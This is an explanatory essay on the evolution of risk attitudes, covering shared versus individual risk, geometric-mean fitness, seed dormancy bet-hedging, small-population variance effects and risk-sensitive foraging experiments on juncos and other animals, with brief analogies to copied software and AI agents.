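# How natural selection shapes attitudes to risk: shared and individual risk in humans, other animals and AI lineages

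## Shared risk, individual risk and how selection ranks types

Evolutionary models of risk-taking predict which attitude to risk would spread through a population if choices between gambles affected how many offspring each individual left. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have worked on this question since the 1950s, and the same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies by copying, including software. The central result depends on whether a gamble has one outcome shared by everyone who takes it or a separate outcome for each individual.

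Suppose each animal in a population of 1,000 has either one offspring or nine, at even odds, and then dies. If every animal tosses its own coin, about half have one offspring and about half have nine, so the next generation numbers close to 5,000 and will seldom miss that figure by more than 300. If what Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call a "single giant coin" decides for all of them, the next generation numbers either 1,000 or 9,000. Each animal has the same odds in both cases. But over two generations, the population with separate coins multiplies by about 5 × 5 = 25, while the population under the giant coin multiplies by 1 × 9 = 9 if one toss is lucky and the other unlucky.

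Economists call a risk aggregate, or shared, when everyone who takes the gamble in a given period gets the same outcome. They call it idiosyncratic, or individual, when each individual gets its own draw. Biologists often call the two environmental and demographic stochasticity, and in finance shared risk is called "systematic". Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives a very harsh winter as the standard case of shared risk and death by predator as a likely case of individual risk, and adds that most real hazards lie somewhere between the two. Predation itself has elements of both. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* lists the number of predators in the environment among the shared factors, since it is common to the whole population, but which animal they catch is a matter of individual luck.

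Risk can also have a shared component when its probabilities are unknown. Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *Adaptive Preferences*, give the example of a new medical treatment. If doctors know its success rate, one patient's recovery is independent of the next patient's, but if the treatment has had little testing, every patient shares the uncertainty about that rate. Another kind of risk is heritable, meaning that an individual's luck tends to pass to its offspring. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) derives rather different attitudes from heritable risk.

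Two kinds of average describe the two coins. The arithmetic mean multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, giving ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5. The geometric mean raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, giving 1^½ × 9^½ = √9 = 3. It is also the exponential of the expected logarithm of the outcomes, which is the form the mathematics mostly uses. The geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, and the gap grows with the spread of the outcomes. An even chance of four or six offspring also has an arithmetic mean of 5, but its geometric mean is about 4.9.

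### Why growth rates and not expected numbers

In these models, a type consists of all individuals who carry the same heritable rule for choosing between gambles. A lineage is a narrower group, consisting of one individual or program and all its descendants or copies. In each generation a type multiplies by some growth factor, such as 5, 1 or 9. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of that factor over many generations. Because growth factors multiply, this rate is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean for a type that faces purely individual risk, and the logarithm of the geometric mean for a type that faces purely shared risk.

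It is not obvious that this is the right measure, because one could instead rank types by expected population size, and the two rankings can differ greatly. If one type takes the giant-coin gamble every generation and members of a cautious type always have four offspring each, the gamblers have the higher arithmetic mean, 5 against 4. Starting from equal numbers, the gamblers' expected population is about nine times that of the cautious type after ten generations and about five billion times after a hundred. But the chance that the gamblers are ahead is about 17 per cent after ten generations and about 0.3 per cent after a hundred. Their high expected population comes from a few very lucky runs, which become rarer over time.

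Sadowski and Sarver prove in general that if one type has a higher long-run growth rate than another, the ratio of its population to the other's grows without limit, with probability one, whatever their starting numbers. This holds even when the type with the lower rate has the larger expected population at every date. They conclude that an observer who arrives late in the process will very probably find that the dominant type is the one with the highest long-run growth rate.

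Okasha reaches the same ranking by comparing population shares. If a steady type, whose members each have exactly five offspring, starts out as common as the giant-coin gamblers, the two types' expected numbers stay equal in every generation. But after one generation the steady type makes up either 36 or 83 per cent of the population, which averages to about 60 per cent. Variation in the gamblers' numbers lowers their expected share, and relative success decides which type survives.

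For mixtures of shared and individual risk, Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a criterion that combines the arithmetic and geometric means. It takes the arithmetic mean of offspring over individual luck within each state of the shared environment, such as a mild or a harsh winter, and then averages the logarithms of those means across states, weighted by probability. A gamble's contribution to growth therefore depends on how it turns out for others as well, and one individual's odds are not enough to determine it.

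### What the models assume

The ranking is this clean because the standard model simplifies a good deal. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) sets out a typical version. Individuals reproduce asexually, live for one generation and make one choice between gambles over numbers of offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's choice rule, except when an occasional mutation introduces a new type. An individual's number of offspring does not depend on how common its type is. The population is very large, and the process runs for many generations.

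Separate coin flips average out only in a large population, and Okasha warns that the argument fails when numbers are small. If a type has only one member, there is no difference between a shared coin and an individual one. Sadowski and Sarver avoid this problem by treating each type as a continuum of individuals. They justify this with results on large finite populations, which show that if a type has a positive long-run growth rate, its probability of extinction shrinks to zero as its initial population becomes large.

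Other assumptions are more doubtful. No population multiplies by five for long, and Robson notes that where resources limit population size, the right criterion might be a type's long-run number instead of its exponential growth rate. He also points to models with more realistic genetics than asexual copying. Robson and Samuelson (2019) show in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that the effect of shared risk on growth depends on which ages it affects and whether it affects births or deaths.

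The models need no assumption about minds. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) assume only that offspring behave identically to their parents, and they note that their results do not require a central nervous system. Sadowski and Sarver observe that selection can also work without genes, through imitation or the movement of resources towards whoever does well, and that it may then go faster. However, earlier studies of those processes did not emphasise correlated risk, and Sadowski and Sarver only suspect that the extension is possible.

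### Attitudes to risk in the economist's sense

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Under expected utility, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The utilities need not measure pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

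A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by their arithmetic mean alone, and so is indifferent between $5 for certain and a coin toss for $1 or $9. A risk-averse person takes the $5. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as the amounts rise, so that the step from $5 to $9 adds less utility than the step from $1 to $5.

The smallest certain sum that the person would accept in place of the gamble shows how strong the aversion is. The usual scale is relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of proportional risk. At 0 the person is risk-neutral and values the coin toss at $5. At 1 utility is logarithmic, and the toss is worth $3. At 2 it is worth $1.80. Heller and Nehama point out that these values are the gamble's arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means (the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). Because the scale concerns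 proportions, a person whose relative risk aversion stays constant would value a toss for $2 or $18 at exactly twice as much.

On this scale, the central result is that when risk to the number of offspring is individual, the type that spreads has a coefficient of 0, meaning it is risk-neutral about offspring. When that risk is shared and all members of a type must choose alike, the type that spreads has a coefficient of 1. If members can choose differently from one another, a type may do better still by dividing them among different options.

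### Offspring and resources

The outcomes of the gambles so far have been numbers of offspring, but animals and people mostly gamble for other things. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* mentions the Martu women of Australia, who can hunt kangaroos, which are large but difficult to catch, or goanna lizards, which are small and plentiful. Both hunts yield meat, so applying the models requires knowing how the amount of meat affects the number of children. The two are seldom proportional, because the first meals keep a family alive and later ones add little.

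An attitude to risk in food can therefore have two separate evolutionary sources, which discussions often conflate. Okasha distinguishes them using a foraging choice between five units of food for certain and an even chance of one unit or nine. The table gives the long-run growth factor per generation for a type that always makes the same choice. In the first row, each unit of food yields one offspring. In the second, the number of offspring is set, for illustration, to the square root of the amount of food.

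| Conversion of food into offspring | 5 units for certain | 1 or 9 units, individual risk | 1 or 9 units, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for one | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Square root | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

If food converts one-for-one into offspring, the gamble lowers growth only when the risk is shared. With diminishing returns, it lowers growth even when each forager's risk is independent, because a bad day takes away more offspring than a good day adds. Sharing the risk then lowers growth further. Diminishing returns alone would therefore lead an animal to avoid variable food sources, so this behaviour does not by itself show that its ancestors faced shared risk.

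Robson and Samuelson give the formula that links the two effects. In the square-root case, it gives a relative risk aversion towards food of one half when the risk is individual and one when it is shared. A difference in behaviour between a shared gamble and an individual gamble with the same odds and prizes would therefore be evidence for the special role of shared risk.

Human decision theory contains a similar distinction. Okasha retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none. An economist infers that the gambler dislikes risk, but the gambler protests that he has no use for a second copy. Many economists see no real difference between the two explanations, since they take a utility function to represent choices, not explain them. The difference is harder to dismiss in biology, because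 researchers can in principle count food and offspring separately and measure how food converts into offspring.

Robson argues that creatures have attitudes to food, even though offspring are what count, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. A taste for the right foods draws on the experience of a great many ancestors.

### Explaining an attitude and justifying it

These models explain which attitudes would spread under stated conditions, but not whether those attitudes are rational or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents expected utility as a theory of what a decision-maker ought to do, and lists risk aversion among the challenges to it. Growth rates imply what someone ought to do only if we add the premise that a person should want the largest possible number of descendants or copies, and few people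 live as if they believed that.

In the example of the two coins, an animal that cared only about its own number of offspring would have no reason to prefer its own coin to the giant one, since its odds are the same with either. Yet the type that avoids the giant coin takes over. Brennan and Lo therefore describe some behaviours that spread under shared risk as suboptimal for the individual but optimal for the population. Okasha asks whether selection might produce irrational preferences in this way. The answer depends partly on whether rationality requires meeting the conditions behind expected utility, which philosophers dispute and no population model can settle.

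An attitude may also outlive the conditions in which it spread. *To maximize or randomize?*, an experimental study of financial choices, suggests that people do not necessarily distinguish shared from individual risks in daily life. They may then apply a habit formed under one kind of risk to the other, where it serves them badly. Selection also has no purpose that could give the resulting attitude authority. Robson and Samuelson write of evolution "selecting for" preferences, but they say explicitly that it does not design agents. In their account, random mutations introduce different rules of choice, the rules lead to different rates of growth, and the fastest-growing one eventually predominates.

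## Population biology finds the geometric-mean rule, 1955–1977

Geneticists came to the rule while trying to explain why populations stay genetically varied. In the 1940s and 1950s they asked what happens to a gene that helps its carriers in some years and harms them in others. Sewall Wright and Motoo Kimura, two founders of mathematical population genetics, concluded that such fluctuations could not maintain genetic variation. *Stable two-allele polymorphisms maintained by fluctuating fitnesses and seed banks* (Turelli, Schemske and Bierzychudek, 2001) traces this mistaken conclusion to mathematical errors and credits Dempster (1955) with the first correct analysis. Dempster's model has two types of haploid organism, which carry one copy of each gene and pass it on unchanged. If the environment varies from generation to generation, the type with the higher geometric mean number of offspring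 eventually makes up the whole population.

The formula was much older. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, found it in Bernoulli's advice to a St Petersburg merchant deciding whether to insure a cargo from Amsterdam. Bernoulli valued the uninsured voyage by the geometric mean of the merchant's possible fortunes. Later biologists credited the idea to one another or, Stearns suggests, thought it too obvious to need a source.

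### Two ways of averaging

Suppose each member of a type has either 2 offspring or 0.5, with equal probability. (Half an offspring can represent an even chance of having one.) The arithmetic mean is 1.25 and the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1. Both are growth rates that follow from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches their expected value.

If the risk is individual, the averaging happens within each generation. The N members of a type make independent draws, and the type's size is multiplied by the average of those draws. One draw has a standard deviation of 0.75, so the average of N draws has a standard deviation of 0.75/√N. For 10,000 members that is 0.0075, so the type grows by a factor very close to 1.25 in practically every generation. After T generations it is about 1.25^T times its original size.

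If the risk is shared, a generation contains only one draw, however many members the type has. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the growth factors of successive generations. The population after T generations is then

N_T = N₀ × W₁ × W₂ × … × W_T.

The law of large numbers applies to sums and this is a product, so the next step is to take logarithms and divide by the number of generations:

(1/T) ln(N_T/N₀) = (1/T)(ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln W_T).

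The right-hand side is now an average of independent draws, and it approaches the expected value of ln W. For this gamble the expected value is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ½ = 0, so the growth factor is e⁰ = 1. Autzen and Okasha (2022) give the general derivation in *On geometric mean fitness*. They add that the long-run growth rate also determines the outcome in models with overlapping generations and continuous time, so the rule is not limited to organisms that all breed once and die together.

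The logarithm therefore enters because reproduction multiplies, not because organisms value offspring logarithmically. Individual luck averages out across a type's members within each generation, before the multiplication, while shared luck affects all members at once and can average out only over time, after it. A third type whose members always have the same number of offspring, anywhere between 1 and 1.25 (say 1.1), would outgrow a type that takes the shared gamble but fall behind one that takes the individual gamble.

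### Hidden genes and dormant seeds

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, which complicates Dempster's result. Haldane and Jayakar (1963), in *Polymorphism due to selection of varying direction*, considered a gene with a dominant and a recessive form in a large population that mates at random. Only individuals with two recessive copies show the recessive trait. Both forms persist when the fitness of these individuals, relative to everyone else's, has an arithmetic mean above one and a geometric mean below one.

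A relative fitness of 2 or 0.4 at even odds satisfies this condition, with an arithmetic mean of 1.2 and a geometric mean of about 0.89. When the recessive form is common, almost everyone shows the recessive trait, and a rare dominant gene multiplies by 0.5 or 2.5 relative to the rest. The geometric mean of these is about 1.12, so the dominant gene spreads. When the recessive form is rare, nearly all its copies are paired with a dominant one, so selection does not act on them. Its frequency then changes in steps so small that gains and losses nearly add up instead of multiplying, and it spreads because its arithmetic mean fitness is above 1. Since each form spreads when rare, neither can disappear. The arithmetic mean matters here even though every individual with the trait faces the same good and bad years.

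Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, asked which behaviour would make a type grow fastest, rather than what happens to given types. The example was an annual plant whose seeds can germinate or lie dormant in the soil. Rees (1994), in *Delayed Germination of Seeds*, explains the dilemma by supposing that reproduction fails completely in some years. A type whose seeds all germinate at once has the highest arithmetic mean growth, but dies out in the first bad year. A type whose seeds never germinate also dies out, because its seeds slowly perish. The best type germinates only some of its seeds each year.

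Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the formulas. Let p be the frequency of good years, Y the number of new seeds from a plant in a good year, V the chance that a dormant seed survives the year, and q the fraction that germinates. If plants leave no seeds in bad years, the long-run growth rate is

p ln[(1 − q)V + qY] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − q)V],

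and the fraction that maximises it is q* = (pY − V)/(Y − V), as long as this is positive. With a yield of 4 seeds, a survival chance of 0.9 and good years half the time, about 35 per cent of the seeds should germinate. The seed population then doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58 per cent in a bad one, a geometric mean of about 1.08. Its arithmetic mean is only 1.29, against 2 for the type that germinates everything. When the yield is very large, the best fraction is close to p itself, so a plant in a place where three years in ten are good should germinate about three seeds in ten.

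This is bet-hedging, which divides a type's members between two options. Research on randomised choice later developed the idea much further. Dormancy can also make mean fitness an unreliable guide to which types persist. Turelli and colleagues studied *Linanthus parryae*, a small Californian desert plant with white or blue flowers. White-flowered plants set more seed in wet years and blue-flowered plants in dry ones. Each plant left between five and 30 seeds in dry years, but hundreds in wet years. Turelli and colleagues show that a form can persist even when both its arithmetic and its geometric mean relative fitness are below one, if it does better than its rival in the years that add most seeds to the soil. White-flowered plants met this condition in the field data, although the models did not fully explain how much the proportions of the two colours changed from year to year.

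### An average that almost no population reaches

Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

The gamble between 2 and 0.5 offspring already shows most of the effect. Its arithmetic mean is 1.25 whoever shares the draw, so after 20 generations the expected population is 1.25²⁰, or about 87 times the start, in both cases. Under individual risk, a large population will in fact be close to that size. Under shared risk, the result depends on how many of the 20 generations were good:

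| Good generations out of 20 | Final size (start = 1) | Probability | Contribution to the expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | ¼ or less | 41% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 11 to 13 | 4 to 64 | 35% | 7.3 |
| 14 or more | 256 or more | 6% | 79.2 |

More than 90 per cent of the expected size comes from the luckiest 6 per cent of histories. A run of 20 good generations has a probability of about one in a million, but it would multiply the population by about a million, so it adds 1 to the total of 87. The median population is the same size as at the start.

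The type that always leaves 1.1 offspring grows to only 6.7 times its original size in the same period, but in 75 per cent of histories the shared gamblers grow less than that.

If the bad outcome is slightly worse, the population can go extinct. With shared factors of 2 and 0.4, the arithmetic mean is 1.2 and the geometric mean is 0.89. After 100 generations the expected population is about 80 million times its starting size, but a population of 10,000 that has had equal numbers of good and bad generations would have shrunk to a seventh of an individual, which means it is extinct. Even a geometric mean of exactly 1 does not prevent extinction, because the logarithm of the population then wanders with no upward trend and eventually falls below any given level.

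How soon this happens depends on more than the geometric mean. Lewontin and Cohen found that the logarithm of population size follows a normal distribution, and *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses this to calculate the chance that a population has fallen to a given size. That chance depends on the spread of the logarithmic growth factors as well as their average. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, tested this in simulations that started with 100 individuals and allowed only whole numbers of them. They fixed the lower growth factor at 0.8 and varied the higher one, adjusting its probability to keep the geometric mean at 0.95. A larger share of populations survived 100 generations when growth fluctuated more. All of these populations would eventually die out, but larger fluctuations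 let some last longer by chance.

### Gillespie's proof and its time scale

Gillespie (1973), in *Natural selection with varying selection coefficients*, returned to Dempster's model and derived the full probability distribution of a type's share in every generation. In an infinitely large population, the share of the type with the higher geometric mean approaches one. If the geometric means are equal, the population still comes to consist almost entirely of one type, but each type is equally likely to take over. Any tendency of the two types to have good years together affects only how fast one takes over, not which one does. When their good years fall at opposite times, one type can replace the other very quickly.

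Gillespie also pointed out that selection in a changing environment can lower a population's mean fitness. For example, when the type with a sure 1.1 offspring displaces the shared gamblers, the average number of offspring falls from 1.25 to 1.1. Kimura's earlier equations did not show this effect because they were based on the types' arithmetic means.

The proof concerns what happens eventually, which can take a long time. Autzen and Okasha cite an example by the biologist Russell Lande in which the type with the higher long-run growth rate may well spend a long period close to disappearing. Stearns warns that if really bad years are rare, risk-taking types can outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. Finding risk-takers in the majority today therefore doesn't disprove the rule, but in such cases the rule is of little help in predicting the next few centuries.

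### Risk that is partly shared

Suppose a type lives in two valleys, half its members in each, and every valley has its own weather. Each valley's population doubles or halves, independently of the other, and the offspring then spread out evenly again. The type as a whole multiplies by 2 with probability one quarter, by 1.25 with probability one half, and by 0.5 with probability one quarter. The geometric mean is

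2^¼ × 1.25^½ × 0.5^¼ = √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

Half of the type's individuals share each outcome, which is already enough independence for the gamble to beat a sure growth factor of 1.1. This result requires the type to spread evenly across the two populations in each generation. If the populations never mixed, each would have a long-run growth factor of 1, and so would the two together.

A common approximation makes the general pattern easier to see. When the variance is small, the geometric mean is about μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² the variance of the type's growth factor. Stearns reports a test of five such approximations on 233 series of stock values, in which all of them came within 1 per cent of the true figure. The variance in this formula is that of the whole type's average, not that of one individual's offspring. If any two members have outcomes with correlation ρ, individual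 luck cancels out in a large population and only the fraction ρ of the individual variance remains. Growth is then approximately

μ − ρσ²/2μ,

where σ² is now the variance for one individual. The table compares this with the exact figure for the gamble between 2 and 0.5, if the type divides itself equally among independent valleys in every generation.

| Number of valleys | Correlation between two members (ρ) | Exact growth factor | Approximation |
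|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.138 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.187 | 1.194 |
| Very many | 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

The approximation is a little too high because doubling and halving are large swings, but it gives the correct order. The penalty on growth is roughly proportional to the correlated part of the variance. Stearns recounts that the biologists Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin recast bet-hedging in these terms in 1990. A trait can help a type by making its members' outcomes less correlated, even if no member's own odds change. Robson's criterion for mixed risks gives exact figures.

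### Individual luck in small populations

All this assumes that individual luck averages out. In 1974 Gillespie showed that it never fully does in a finite population, so selection also acts against individual variance.

The reason is that an individual's extra offspring also enlarge the population in which its share is measured. Suppose that in a population of N everyone has exactly one offspring, except for one gambler who has none or two at even odds. If the gambler has two, they make up 2/(N + 1) of the next generation. If it has none, its share is zero. The gambler's average share is therefore 1/(N + 1), slightly less than the 1/N it started with. The fall is about 9 per cent in a population of ten and about 0.1 per cent in a population of 1,000.

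In Gillespie's general formula, a type's effective fitness is μ − σ²/N, where μ is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance between individuals within a generation, and N is the population size. Shpak and Proulx (2006) describe this inverse dependence on population size as the common conclusion of several later models. When the mean is near one, shared variance of size σ² lowers a type's effective fitness by about σ²/2 at any population size. The same amount of individual variance lowers it by a fiftieth as much in a population of 100, and by a five-hundredth as much in a population of 1,000. A gamble with a mean of 1.01 offspring and an individual variance of 1 would lose to a sure single offspring in populations below 100 and win in larger ones.

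In 1977 Gillespie presented selection against variance in offspring number as a new evolutionary principle. Stearns notes that the underlying approximation is an exercise in a standard statistics textbook.

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013; revised journal version 2015), Hintze, Olson and colleagues used simulations to test whether this effect could account for human caution. Each simulated individual inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambled once in its life. With probability χ it received a payoff of 1/χ, and otherwise nothing. Every value of χ therefore gave an average payoff of 1, but the variance was 1/χ − 1, which is 0 for χ = 1 and 99 for χ = 0.01. Individuals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, the population size was fixed, and 1 per cent of offspring received a new random χ.

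If selection favored neither safer nor riskier gambles, the average χ after many generations would be 0.5. In populations of 100, Hintze and colleagues found an average of 0.69 at generation 950, across 1,000 runs. Populations of 50 also evolved a clear preference for safer gambles, while those of 5,000 and 10,000 showed little or none. The researchers put the upper limit for this effect at about 1,000 individuals. Even in small populations, strategies varied widely, and some individuals remained extreme gamblers.

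A second set of runs divided 16,384 individuals into 128 groups of 128. Safer strategies evolved again, however many individuals moved between groups each generation. Hintze and colleagues connect this with estimates that humans lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. They also found that the preference for safer strategies weakened when everyone received a fixed payoff on top of the gamble's, or when individuals gambled many times in a lifetime. They therefore suggest that rare events with very high stakes, such as competition for mates, may have shaped human attitudes to risk.

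The simulations confirm the direction of Gillespie's effect better than its size. In a separate test, Hintze and colleagues placed a single individual with the safe strategy among 49 gamblers and counted how often its descendants took over. The results fitted the theory only if the researchers assumed about half the advantage that Gillespie's formula gives.

Two features of the simulations also affect how well they apply to humans. The first is the mutation rate. Gillespie's analysis leaves out mutation, and the safer type's chance of taking over from a given starting share is then the same in populations of any size, because its advantage and the random fluctuations shrink together. In the simulations, 1 per cent of newborns received a random strategy at every population size. In a population of 10,000, a safe individual's advantage over one with χ = 0.5 is about one in 10,000, which is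 too small to overcome this much mutation. The limit of 1,000 individuals therefore partly reflects the chosen mutation rate. The second feature is that members of a group competed only with one another for a fixed number of places, however well the group had done. If successful human groups grew at the expense of others, or sent out more migrants, less of a lucky gambler's gains would have come from close neighbours, and selection for caution would have been weaker.

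## When hungry animals gamble: foraging research from 1980

Population biologists compared types over many generations, while foraging researchers studied what one animal chooses in an afternoon. In 1980 Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam reported that birds' preference between a fixed amount of food and a gamble with the same average depended on whether they were getting enough to eat. Most foraging models of the 1970s had assumed that animals maximise their average rate of energy gain, which would leave a bird indifferent between three seeds for certain and an even chance of none or six.

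### Juncos and millet seeds

Caraco and colleagues gave seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small seed-eating songbirds, repeated choices between two feeding stations in an aviary. One station always held the same number of seeds, and the other held a number that varied around the same average. The experimenters controlled hunger by changing how long a bird went without food beforehand and how long it waited between choices. Five birds got food fast enough to maintain their weight, and all five preferred the constant station. Four birds got food too slowly to meet their needs, and they preferred the variable one. Two of the seven birds were tested under both conditions, and their preference switched when the feeding rate changed.

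*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) followed this up with four birds of a related species. At 10 °C with ten hours of light, a bird ate about 765 millet seeds a day to hold its weight. It ate 163 in the first hour and a half, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours, then supplied 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour. In each experiment, a bird first made 24 visits with only one station open at a time, to learn what each offered, and then had 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more of these for one station as a preference.

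| Seeds on offer for the rest of the day (602 needed) | Experiments | Preferred constant | No clear preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 585 | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 270 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a flaw in these early experiments. To keep each bird on its intended budget, the experimenters made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable station therefore varied in delay as well as amount, and animals usually prefer variable delays to fixed ones. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the temperature instead of the feeding schedule. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds for certain and an even chance of one or seven. They chose the variable station 37 per cent of the time at 19 °C and 60 per cent of the time at 1 °C, when keeping warm took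 more energy.

### Reaching a threshold by nightfall

David Stephens published the standard explanation in 1981. A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so it needs a certain level of reserves by dusk to avoid starving. In the simplest version of the model, food beyond that level does not improve its chance of survival. The bird should therefore minimise its chance of falling short.

Suppose a bird has time for 100 more visits to food and must make them all in one of two patches. Both yield an average of three seeds a visit. Each visit yields two or four seeds with equal probability in the steady patch, and none or six in the variable patch. The sum of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, so in either patch the bird's total roughly follows a bell curve centered on 300 seeds. The standard deviation for one visit is 1 seed in the steady patch and 3 in the variable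 patch. For the total over 100 visits, it is √100 = 10 times as large, or 10 seeds in the steady patch and 30 in the variable patch.

If the bird needs R seeds, its chance of surviving the night is

1 − Φ(z), with z = (R − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average total, σ its standard deviation and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a bird that needs 290 seeds, z is −1 in the steady patch and −⅓ in the variable one.

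| Seeds needed | Survival in the steady patch (σ = 10) | Survival in the variable patch (σ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 290 | 84% | 63% |
| 300 | 50% | 50% |
| 310 | 16% | 37% |
| 360 | under 0.1% | 2% |

The formula shows why the ranking flips. When the average total exceeds the requirement (a positive budget), R − μ is negative, so a smaller σ pushes z further below zero and raises survival. When the average falls short (a negative budget), R − μ is positive, so a larger σ raises survival by bringing z closer to zero. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through this derivation and note that survival is highest with the smallest available variance on a positive budget and the largest on a negative one. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, suggests that the juncos in the 1980 research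 may have been minimising their chance of a shortfall in this way.

The rule works because survival depends on getting a threshold amount of food. A bird that expects to fall slightly short has nothing to lose from a bad day, and a good day may save its life. With only diminishing returns, as in the square-root example, variability always counts against a food source.

This argument does not require shared risk. If 10,000 birds each need 310 seeds and have independent luck, about 3,700 will survive in the variable patch and about 1,600 in the steady one. Under individual risk, what matters is the average number of survivors, which the gamble raises, so the geometric mean is not needed. Each junco in the aviaries had its own luck, so the experiments could not test whether selection had favoured a special aversion to shared risk. The argument also applies outside biology when something must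 reach a threshold by a deadline, such as an AI agent that shuts down if it cannot pay for computing time.

### More choices and more thresholds

Stephens's bird makes one choice for the whole day. In 1983 John Krebs and colleagues objected that such a bird would gamble only when it was more likely than not to die that night, which must be rare. But gambling is less dangerous if the bird can choose again after each visit. Suppose it needs seven seeds from its last two visits. On each visit it can take either three seeds for certain or an even chance of none or six. Two safe choices yield six seeds, so the bird dies. If it gambles both times, it survives only if both gambles succeed, a one in four chance. If it gambles first and plays safe after a win, it survives half the time. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara analysed such sequences in 1982 and found that a version of the rule still holds.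 The best choice at each moment depends on whether the bird's expected reserves at dusk are above or below the threshold.

The prediction changes more if the model covers animals, such as shrews, that can starve while they are still foraging. If this is the only danger, an animal that on average takes in food faster than it burns it should always avoid risk. If the animal can also starve overnight, it should avoid risk except when dusk is near and its reserves are too low to last the night.

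An animal that can also reproduce if it eats enough has a second threshold. In *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, Houston and Rosenström (2023) give an example where survival is worth 5 units of reproductive value and survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7. A constant food source that ensures survival without reproduction is worth 5. A moderately variable source that ensures survival and allows reproduction half the time is worth 6. A highly variable source with even odds of reproduction or death is worth only 3.5. The animal should therefore prefer intermediate variability, as wild rufous hummingbirds did in a 1999 experiment by Andrew Hurly and Michael Oseen.

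These models are more realistic, but they make the theory harder to test. An animal on a positive budget may do better by avoiding risk or by seeking it, depending on its reserves, the time of day and its prospects of reproducing. Kacelnik and Bateson complain that whenever an experiment fails to support the energy budget rule, someone can say that it tested the wrong model.

### The record in animals

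Kacelnik and Bateson collected 59 papers on 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most experiments that varied the amount of food without varying hunger found risk aversion, and some found indifference. When the delay before food varied, animals almost always preferred the variable option.

In 24 of the papers, researchers tried to change the animals' energy budgets, 18 with variable amounts of food, five with variable delays and one with both. Fourteen of the experiments with variable amounts found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from significant risk aversion to significant risk-seeking. Caraco and various colleagues ran four of those eight, and the others were on two species of fish, a warbler and the common shrew. Experiments with delays produced no convincing switch. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the evidence was even weaker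 than it looked, because experiments in which hunger makes no difference are harder to publish.

Body size may explain part of the pattern. Among birds, small species switched more often than jays, starlings and pigeons, which carry enough reserves to survive a bad day. Pigeons can live for long periods at 75 or 80 per cent of their normal weight, so it is unclear whether a pigeon at that weight is on a negative budget. Experiments with pigeons at 80 or 85 per cent found risk aversion twice, indifference three times and risk-seeking three times. However, the experiments on delays all used larger species, so the failures in those experiments could be due to either the type of risk or the size of the animal.

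Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reassessed the literature in 2013 and found that only 10 of 35 studies showed the predicted switch for variable amounts. The share of failures had grown over time. They argued that the theory gave no reason to expect even the early successes, because its models assume that animals know the probabilities.

Kacelnik and Bateson had already examined the assumption that the animal knows the odds, using the 1990 temperature experiment. A junco that preferred the constant station might visit the variable one only 24 times in the whole experiment. It would need about 96 visits to estimate an even chance to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Such uncertainty generally makes gambling less attractive in the models, so the birds' behaviour at 1 °C is not simply what the rule predicts for a well-informed animal.

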